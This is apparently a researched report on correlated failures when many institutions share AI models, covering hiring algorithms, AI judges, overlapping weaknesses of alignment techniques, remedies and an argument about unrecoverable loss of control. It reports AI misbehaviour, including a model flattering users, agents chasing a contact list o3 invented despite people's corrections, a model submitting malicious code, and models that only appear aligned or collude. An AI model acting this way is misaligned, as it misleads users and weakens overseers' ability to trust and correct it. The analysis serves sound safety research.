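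Critics of central control can cite the same cases. One new reward and one line of old text reached all those users because a single company could change every copy at once. If 500 hospitals had each used a separate model, a mistake in one model would have reached only that hospital's patients, who could have gone elsewhere for a second opinion.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on how long the flaw goes unnoticed. Suppose a flawed model handles a million files a day and the developer needs two days to correct it. If somebody notices the flaw after three days, it affects 5 million files. If nobody notices for four months, it affects about 122 million, and an instant correction would spare only 2 million. Developers can already make corrections quickly, so faster detection would usually help more than faster correction.

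The times in the table are probably shorter than average, because companies write post-mortems about faults that somebody found, and most of these were conspicuous. Flattery annoyed users, Grok insulted people in public, and mentions of goblins were out of place in answers about software. AISI found the attack three days after the misconduct began, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

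Restoring the old GPT-4o could not reverse what people had already done on the faulty version's advice. A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o, but GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, already had the goblin habit.

Central correction works least well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, and the developer cannot change that copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each hospital has to hear about it, test it and install it, and some never will. A hospital that has trained its copy further on its own data may have to repeat that training on the new version.

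These hospitals have some protection against bad updates, because a faulty new version reaches them only if they install it. Those that wait a few weeks could avoid an error like the one in GPT-4o. But if the original file contains the flaw, some copies may keep closing incomplete cases for years after the developer corrects it.

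## Evidence from employers using the same hiring algorithm

Users could see GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's insults, but a hiring algorithm's mistakes are harder to notice. A rejected applicant usually learns only of the rejection, and the employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job. Researchers have nevertheless obtained one vendor's decisions for 156 employers, and theoretical work on shared hiring algorithms helps to interpret them.

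### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking. The firms' own rankings contain independent mistakes. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either, but it is the same for both firms. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

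Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are ordinary. A firm's own ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and near the bottom otherwise. The vendor's ranking puts that candidate first 80% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate then depends on what both firms do:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
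| Firm uses its own ranking | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the vendor's ranking | 56% | 40% |

The vendor's ranking finds the outstanding candidate 80% of the time. If both firms use it, whichever goes first makes the hire, so each has a 40% chance. A firm that went back to its own ranking would succeed 60% of the time when it went first. When it went second, it would succeed only if the vendor's ranking had missed the candidate and its own had not, which happens 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. Its overall chance would be 36%.

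The vendor's ranking is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. But if both firms had kept their own rankings, at least one would have found the outstanding candidate 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, giving each firm a 42% chance of hiring that person. Although each firm has improved its ranking, both now hire worse people on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey.

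The two firms would do best as a pair if only one used the vendor's ranking, with a 92% chance that one of them finds the outstanding candidate. That arrangement wouldn't last, because the other firm could raise its own chance of finding the candidate from 36% to 40% by switching to the vendor's ranking.

The paradox occurs only if the vendor's ranking is better by a limited amount. In this example, its accuracy has to be between 75% and 84%. Above 84%, both firms gain from using it. Below 75%, a firm whose rival uses the vendor's ranking does better with its own.

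Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general result under two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose, even though they would do better if neither used it.

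Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and one particular kind of random error, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

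Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated mostly small losses. In an example with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse with the shared ranking. In another with three firms, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a small loss could still last a long time, because it occurs in ordinary conditions and no sudden failure draws attention to it.

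### Who gets hired when many firms share a score

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analyses a more realistic labour market than two firms with one vacancy each. The market has many firms, many applicants and fewer jobs than applicants. Each applicant has a true value, v, which firms observe with random error. Every firm makes an offer to each applicant who scores above a cutoff, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the vacancies. Applicants accept the offer they like best.

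If all firms share one algorithm, an applicant has a single error, e, and gets a job when:

v + e > cutoff

If each of m firms scores applicants separately, one high score is enough, so an applicant gets a job when:

v + the largest of e₁, e₂, … eₘ > cutoff

The cutoff is higher when firms score applicants separately, because more applicants get at least one lucky score. As the number of firms grows, each applicant's largest error becomes nearly the same, so who is hired depends on the applicants' true values. Peng and Garg compare this to judging students by their best result in a long series of tests. Together, the firms pick almost exactly the best applicants, even if each firm's scores are very noisy, whereas a shared algorithm's mistakes remain however many firms use it.

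This result holds only if very large errors are rare, as they are on a bell curve. In later work, Peng and Garg found that if extreme errors are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and separate scoring is no better than choosing at random.

Applicants fare differently from firms. Peng and Garg illustrate this with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 openings. 500 people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With a shared algorithm, anyone who gets an offer from one firm gets an offer from all of them, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice, whereas with separate scores many have to settle for a firm they like less. For a strong applicant, a shared algorithm raises the chance of getting the ideal job but lowers the chance of getting any job. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, the applicants who were hired also got jobs they liked better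 under a shared algorithm.

Both studies also found that sending more applications helps less when firms share an algorithm. Peng and Garg point out that this reduces the advantage of people who can afford to apply widely. They cite US college admissions, where applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

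*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, speed of thought and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored at least 0.5. It did not recommend the other 42%. Each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to look at those people again.

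Few employers used exactly the same model. The company had 555 models, and Bommasani and colleagues identified only 42 that served more than one employer. So the study mostly measures what happens when employers share a vendor, a set of games, a training method and a pool of comparison profiles. Copies of one model could produce more overlap than the study found.

Most people applied for only one position. Among those who applied for four, 10% got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied for ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got none. At every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than Bommasani and colleagues would have expected from independent decisions. They calculated the expected figure by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied for.

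These rejections could be linked because the company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other positions. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result could affect every application they made for most of a year.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make different algorithms fail the same people. They divided the rate at which all the algorithms failed the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three standard datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many tasks, gave mixed results. Training only a small final layer on top of the unchanged shared model made outcomes more alike than adjusting the whole model did. Employers that only write instructions for a language model also leave its weights unchanged, so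 they may well end up with similar decisions, although the experiments didn't test this.

### Whether other employers reject people independently

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with those of an earlier experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Some of those companies probably used algorithms, but they did not all use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and other personal characteristics as if they came from one applicant.

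The results were close to what independent decisions would produce. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard nothing from either company, compared with an expected 57.7%. Among those with 16, 1.5% heard nothing, compared with an expected 1.2%. To Bommasani and colleagues, this suggests that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised screening.

The comparison is weakened by a difference between the applicants. The economists designed the fictitious ones to be about equally appealing, but real applicants vary, and when one employer rejects someone for good reason, the next is more likely to do the same. Such variation makes rejections coincide even when employers decide separately, as Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about difficult inputs implies.

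Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 64% chance, so that the average is 42%. Four employers who decide independently would then all reject the same person this often:

(0.20⁴ + 0.64⁴) / 2 = 8.5%

Using only the average gives an expected rate of 0.42⁴, or 3.1%. Differences between applicants could therefore explain much of the gap in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't tell how much of the overlap came from the vendor's methods. A better comparison would send the same real applicants through several vendors' systems.

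### Applying everywhere

Pymetrics could run any of its models on an applicant's stored game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could also examine what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They drew a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and pymetrics was able to score 939 of them with 495 models. Every one of the 939 was recommended by some models, and the least successful applicant was recommended by 52, or about 11% of the total.

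No one applies for every job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each person, they took the models that had assessed that person and added every model that shared an applicant with one of them. They then picked models at random from this set, which averaged 145 models per person. Each person needed 25 applications to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The figure of 25 is approximate because 0.1% of the sample of 939 is about one person.

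These results are partly reassuring for applicants. The models differed enough that everyone in the sample would eventually have been recommended if they had kept applying. But a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, who may still reject it, and most people in the data sent only one application to a pymetrics client.

The study also found racial disparities that a regulator would have missed by checking only the vendor's overall figures. US regulators look more closely at a hiring process if it selects one racial group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, every group passed this test. When they examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed it for Black applicants, and 25.9% of applications from Black applicants went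 to the failing positions.

The data end in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, and games may differ from other ways of screening applicants. Newer systems can use language models to read résumés. Employers also have more reason to screen automatically, because companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. Neither the 4% nor the 25-application figure is an estimate for these newer systems.

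### A fixed number of jobs

Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of a shared ranking, but has since argued that critics overstate those dangers. Hedden and Raghavan examine the main objections to algorithmic monoculture and find most of them weak. Their paper was the basis for news reports in September and October 2026 that a single hiring algorithm may be less harmful than people had feared. Zewe (2026), in *The effects of an “algorithmic monoculture” depend on the details*, reports Hedden's more cautious view that monoculture is hard to judge in general because its effects depend on details such as the field and the algorithm's accuracy.

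The most common objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) gave an influential version of it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that employers want to fill a certain number of vacancies. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by the next, because the higher-ranked candidates have already gone. The shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do.

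If firms share an algorithm, the same people might go without a job every year, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that separate algorithms would prevent this. In their example, one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. A year later, both firms completely reverse their rankings, and B still gets no job. If the firms shared one ranking, a change in who was ranked last would always change who went without a job.

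Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole racial or other social group. If every available algorithm is so biased that it ranks all members of some group last, a shared algorithm is more likely to do this, because separate algorithms would be biased against different groups. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but several separate ones still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan think neither assumption is clearly more realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

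The argument about fixed vacancies is convincing for jobs, but it doesn't contradict the pymetrics findings. Pymetrics recommended everyone who scored at least 0.5, regardless of the number of vacancies. The number of people every employer screens out can therefore rise even if the number hired stays the same. Bommasani and colleagues measured recommendations and did not know who was hired, while Hedden and Raghavan modelled a market in which algorithms do all the hiring.

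### What employers fail to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which each firm's estimate of a candidate contained an independent error. Firms that used their own estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate. But firms did best when they shared an ensemble, a system that combines several algorithms. The ensemble averaged all the firms' estimates, so every hiring decision used information from every firm.

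An ensemble could be expensive in practice. One employer might use a personality test and another look at social media, and a vendor combining the two methods would have to do both. Employers would also need a reason to share what they had learned with competitors.

The simulation also leaves out shared mistakes, which averaging can't remove. An ensemble of 20 algorithms that all undervalue people who took time off to raise children would also undervalue them.

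Another objection, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling, is that employers who share an algorithm may stop trying unfamiliar kinds of candidate. Suppose people with an unusual qualification make excellent employees, but the first few hired happen to do badly. An algorithm that always recommends the best prospects on current evidence will stop recommending them, so it will get no new evidence to correct its estimate. Employers who keep separate records are less likely to all have the same bad luck. If each of five employers has an independent 20% chance of giving up on these candidates too early, the chance that all five do so is about 0.03%.

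To test this idea, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. The group was more likely to end up wrong about which option was better when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups kept their own. The problem is less severe in hiring, because firms can't all hire the same favourite and have to try others. But in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information still did better than firms that started with the same information. Pooling all the initial information also helped.

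Firms also have a reason to look for people their rivals overlook. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use the shared scores strategically instead of all interviewing the top-scoring candidates. Hedden and Raghavan cite a related proof that when firms are free to choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. In the example with one outstanding candidate, firms find that candidate 92% of the time under the best arrangement and 80% of the time when they make their own choices, a ratio of only 1.15. A firm can respond this way only if it suspects the algorithm is missing good people, but its records contain little about the people it rejected.

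### Being seen by a person

In a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel focuses on whether a person considers an application at all. On this view, an applicant has a chance at a job only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a person will consider them. People whom every employer screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

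Hedden and Raghavan compare this to a sports team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give a rejected applicant practice or encouragement, and that some people may value human attention for its own sake. But they think it is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job and may never learn that anyone read the application.

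Those who side with Creel can reply that even if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of different people employers consider may not be. If ten employers each read 100 applications, a shared algorithm could send them all the same 100 people, while separate algorithms could send them several hundred different people without adding to anyone's reading. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, where interviews were not limited in the way jobs are, the number of people who got no interviews depended heavily on whether the models were shared or different.

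Human attention also has a value apart from fairness to the applicant. A recruiter who meets people with low scores may discover that the scores are wrong. If every employer screens out the same people, nobody can find this out. This reply seems stronger than the claim that a rejected applicant benefits from having their application read, and Hedden and Raghavan's own argument about unfamiliar candidates supports it.

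### A shared measure of a good worker

The pymetrics models come closer to sharing an objective than most of the exam results do. Each employer wanted good workers, but the models picked out applicants who played the games like people already in the job, which is only a proxy for being good at the work. An employer whose current staff were mediocre, or all had similar backgrounds, would have got a model that picked out similar applicants. Each employer supplied different employees as examples, but the method was the same, and Bommasani and colleagues could not check how well it predicted performance.

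When employers all use the same proxy, applicants also have a single target to aim at. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which learning to beat one test raises a person's score on that test a lot, while becoming better at the job raises every score a little. Learning to beat one test helps applicants most when all employers use that test. Averaging scores from several tests would reduce this incentive if becoming better at the job raised the average by more than practising for one test did.

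If the proxy was flawed, some people were probably treated unfairly and some employers probably hired worse staff than they could have. But employers still filled their vacancies, and a poor choice at one firm didn't stop another from operating. Neither the models nor the field study describes anything like a breakdown. The mistakes were also spread over four years, and no single event made all the hiring models go wrong in the same week.

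Vacancies limit the damage in hiring because rejecting one applicant leaves the job open for another. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work for the related reason that decisions in those fields have a different structure. The hospital's case-handling model has no vacancies to fill. It can close one patient's file without having to keep another open, so it could wrongly close every incomplete file it receives.

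## Whether mixing models and adding AI checkers restores independence

A hospital worried about wrongly closed files could have a second AI model review every closure, much as developers use models as judges in training. When work is too long or difficult for people to check, AI review may be the only kind available. The review is less useful the more often both models are wrong about the same cases.

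### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score called CAPA. It starts from how often two models give the same answer and allows for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

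Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. Now suppose both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, choosing the same wrong option on nine of those 12. They agree on 81 questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.45. If they chose the same wrong option on only three of the 12, CAPA would be 0.28. An older measure, based only on whether each model was right, gives 0.5 in both cases. Whether the wrong answers match matters to the hospital because a reviewer that gives a different wrong answer at least produces a disagreement that someone can investigate.

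Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. This was partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the small model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

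A developer therefore can't remove the bias just by having no model grade its own output. These judges date from 2024, but the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges in 2026 also shared many errors.

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already specialised in a task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, surpassing that of their teachers. They gained most on tasks where they had differed most from their teachers before training. The pattern weakened but persisted when the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between teacher and student.

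They also compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found higher CAPA scores among the more accurate ones. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend. That conclusion calls for caution, because when Jo and colleagues later studied data from the same leaderboard, many of the correlations they measured shrank once they adjusted for difficulty. Nobody has yet shown that similarity causes the judges' bias, which would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

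### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about the methods developers use to make models behave well. They reason through whether each of seven methods might fail under each of seven conditions.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. One uses feedback from people, another uses feedback from an AI model that follows written principles, and the third uses feedback from a weaker model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, and developers train a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.

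| Condition under which a technique may fail | Techniques affected |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | All three kinds of feedback, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| A model only appears to share its developers' aims, from early in training | All three kinds of feedback, representation engineering |
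| Training on one narrow bad task causes bad behaviour elsewhere | All three kinds of feedback, debate |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing one | All three kinds of feedback, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weaker-model feedback, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |

The most widely shared weakness appears in the hospital example, where a model that handled complete files well in training is later given incomplete ones. The three kinds of feedback have five weaknesses in common, so a developer who combined them would get much less protection than three independent layers would provide. These three are also the easiest techniques to add to current models.

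Debate and representation engineering overlap only in the first row of the table, and Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. They know of no leading general-purpose system that uses debate. Scientist AI has one clear weakness, the fewest in the table, while iterated amplification and representation engineering have two each. But Scientist AI and iterated amplification would probably be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that competing companies would be tempted to do without them.

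The table records reasoned judgements, not measurements. It doesn't give the probability of any failure, and two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

Their advice on priorities doesn't depend on these details. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the rest. Suppose a hospital's first check misses 10% of faults. A second check of the same kind also misses 10%, including half of those the first one missed, so 5% of faults get past both. A check that misses 30% of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the first check's, would let only 3% past both, so a buyer who chose the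 second check by accuracy alone would let more faults through.

### What each remedy can change

Institutions can share a model's weights, its training objective, its instructions or its inputs. Three remedies could make their decisions more independent, but none reliably deals with all four.

| Remedy | Weights | Training objective | Instructions | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different suppliers | Yes | Only if the suppliers reward different things | No | No |
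| Models trained to err differently | Yes | No | No | No |
| People who decide some cases themselves | Yes | Yes, unless they have the same targets | Only if they don't use the same template | Partly, since they can ask for a missing page |

Institutions can also disclose which models they use and test those models together. This can show the institutions what they share and how much harm it does, but it doesn't remove any of it.

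### Choosing models that differ

Whether two models come from the same company may not predict how well they will check each other. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company mattered, but Ross and colleagues did not.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests a measure that ignores the company and looks only at what the models write. It collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from 38 models, and compared the answers with a program that compresses text. If C is the length of a text after compression, the distance between answers x and y is:

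Distance = [C(x and y joined) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 800 bytes, the distance is 0.8. If it compresses to 650 because the answers share phrases and structure, the distance is 0.5. The researchers then scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer and measured the distances again. They removed whatever they could predict from the scrambled versions, which left differences in how models arrange their answers rather than in length or how often each letter appears.

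To see whether a buyer could use this, the researchers scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models. They compared the 200 most diverse groups with other groups whose members were about as accurate. When the groups answered test questions by majority vote, the diverse ones gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for the others. Selecting models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer errors. A stricter rule, requiring four of the five models to agree, mostly made the diverse groups leave more questions unanswered.

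Removing one wrong answer in ten is useful, and a hospital could calculate the measure without knowing any right answers or how the models work. But the comparison was with equally accurate groups, so it doesn't show what a hospital would lose by choosing more varied models over the most accurate ones. The researchers think the benefit is modest partly because current models vary so little. They used test questions with fixed answers and left agents that use tools to future work.

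One public experiment shows that mixing suppliers can achieve little when the models work together. In the AI Village, run by the project AI Digest, agents built on different companies' models share files and a group chat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes how four of the agents were organising an event in 2025 when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

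This episode shows that models from different suppliers can lose their independence by reading the same files. It provides little evidence about flaws that models have from the start, because the error spread from one agent to the others. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents answer before they see one another's answers, and that shared files record who created them and on what evidence. A hospital could do the same for second opinions by hiding the first model's decision from the reviewer.

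### Training models to err differently

Developers might also train models so that their mistakes fall on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and examines whether a developer with one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same applicant.

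The simplest method is to train each model on a separate random sample of the data. If a model trained on a sample of a given size has probability q of misjudging a particular applicant, the chance that three models trained on separate samples of that size all misjudge the applicant is q³. When q is 20%, q³ is 0.8%. The developer must either collect three times as much data or give each model a third of it, which generally makes each one less accurate.

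A more surprising method trains every model on all the data and changes only the random choices made during training. It works if training is stable, in the sense that the same random choices lead to the same prediction about an applicant even when the training data come from a different sample. Suppose two samples lead to different predictions with probability at most ρ, and q is below one half. Then, for a proportion of at least 1 − √ρ of possible training sets:

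Chance that all k models misjudge the applicant ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, the limit is 2.7% for three models and about 0.24% for five, and it holds for at least 90% of training sets. A stable method can still produce models with different errors. Because the choice of sample hardly affects its predictions, most mistakes must come from the random choices, and each new set of random choices is another chance to judge the applicant correctly. But training this stable needs a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that splitting the data is more practical unless the developer wants stability for some other reason.

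Neither method can supply information that the data lack. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a well-qualified group with unusual records, and the training set contains 1,000 people chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that the set includes nobody from that group, in which case every model may reject all of the group's members. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. Similarly, if all the hospital files used in training were complete, retraining the model with new random choices would not teach it how to handle an incomplete one.

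Firms that adapt the same base model are also more likely to make the same mistakes, even if they adapt it separately. Suppose half of the available base models lead to a 2% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, and the other half lead to a 38% chance, so the average is 20%. If three firms each pick a base model at random and adapt it separately, all three misjudge the applicant 0.8% of the time. If they separately adapt the same randomly chosen base model, all three do so 2.7% of the time, although each firm's own error rate is still 20%. This is Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applied to base models instead of inputs.

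Training models on separate shares of the data is least suited to a flawed objective, because Cohen and colleagues assume in their main results that the training data are labeled correctly. If a developer labels every closed file as a success, the models will all learn to close files, and the developer's figures will show no errors. Cohen and colleagues also prove their results for simple classifiers and leave models that generate text to future work.

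### People who still do the work

A clerk who knows how to handle a file can provide the independence that a second model lacks. But Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 framework that agents can act faster than people can check them, and that reviewers under this pressure start to trust whatever they see. After enough approvals, they may click through by reflex and eventually lose the skills needed to spot a mistake.

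The framework recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer handles and giving reviewers the authority to stop or reverse what an agent does. It also suggests slipping known mistakes into the queue and comparing how many the reviewers catch with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. To maintain people's skills, it recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for them.

Having people handle even a small proportion of cases independently could expose a shared flaw quickly. Suppose a model wrongly closes 2% of a hospital's files, and a clerk works through 100 randomly chosen files a day without seeing the model's decisions. Each day, there is an 87% chance that the clerk's batch includes at least one wrongly closed file. If the clerk handles that file correctly, comparing the two decisions will reveal the mistake. A clerk who only approved closures would see the model's decision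 along with the file.

Using clerks adds to the hospital's wage bill, causes delays, and loses some accuracy if the clerks make more mistakes than the model on ordinary files. The clerks also have to be free of the model's flawed objective. If a manager sets them a target for closing cases, their objective is much the same as the model's.

Human fallback has the longest record outside the laboratory. Airbus A310 crews had backup procedures for when the flap computers disagreed, and in July 2026 a human reviewer rejected malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted to a software project. Neither case shows how well a clerk would do after two years of approving a model's decisions.

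### Listing and testing shared models

A hospital can't tell whether its insurer's opinion is separate from its own unless it knows which model the insurer uses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends that financial firms keep an inventory of what their agents share, including the base model, prompt templates, tool definitions and document collections, with a version number and an independent review for each entry. This inventory would cover weights, instructions and some inputs without reducing accuracy.

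The paper also argues that a firm should get no credit for diversification when its agents share a base model. Suppose a firm sets aside £1 million against the possible losses of each of ten agents. If the losses were independent and followed a bell curve, about £3.2 million would cover all ten with the same level of confidence, because independent losses partly cancel out. If they all occur together, the firm needs the full £10 million. Such a rule would give firms a financial reason to find out what their agents have in common.

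An internal inventory doesn't help the hospital unless the insurer discloses its own. The closest existing substitute for that disclosure is the industry survey, which usually records the developer but not the model. The Financial Stability Board has suggested that authorities count the users of each model. This would fill part of the gap, but two firms could still share instructions or a faulty form without sharing a model.

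Once institutions disclose what they share, testing can show how much it matters. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), an earlier guide by some of the same researchers, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for correlated errors among agents built on the same or similar models. In its example, a bank has five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model. Criminals find wording that the base model misreads, all five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

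The guide suggests giving all the agents the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud, and checking whether they disagree less about the new kinds than about familiar ones. It also proposes scoring how similar the agents' answers are, but warns that agents can express the same idea in different words or reach similar wording by different reasoning. Agents can also agree because they are all right, so the test is far more informative when the tester knows the correct answers.

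An auditor could run such a test across institutions by giving the same 200 incomplete files to the hospital's model and the insurer's. If each model wrongly closed 60 files, and 50 of those were the same files, the insurer's model would catch only ten of the hospital model's mistakes.

The pymetrics hiring study came closest to this in practice, because the vendor could run hundreds of its models on the same applicants. If the models came from separate suppliers, someone, probably a regulator, would need permission to test them all.

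The auditor would also need realistic test cases, but data on agents' failures are scarce, according to Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework. Public databases mostly contain dramatic incidents, and organisations have little reason to publish the subtler failures they find internally. For example, a hospital that discovered its model had been closing incomplete files would have the cases an auditor needs to test the insurer's model, but good reasons to keep them private.

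## The argument that a shared failure could be impossible to recover from

People recovered from most of the failures described so far. Seed companies replaced the susceptible corn in two seasons, share prices recovered within a week in August 2007, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Anyone who argues that AI could cause a permanent disaster has to explain what would prevent a similar recovery.

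Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to an unrecoverable failure into four steps. Something must go wrong, the harm must spread, attempts to stop it must fail, and people must then be unable to rebuild. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. They count three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, a collapse that leaves civilisation beyond repair, and a lasting loss of people's influence over their own future. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt.

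### A slow failure and a sudden one

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay by an AI safety researcher, presents an influential version of the argument. It describes two ways people could lose control.

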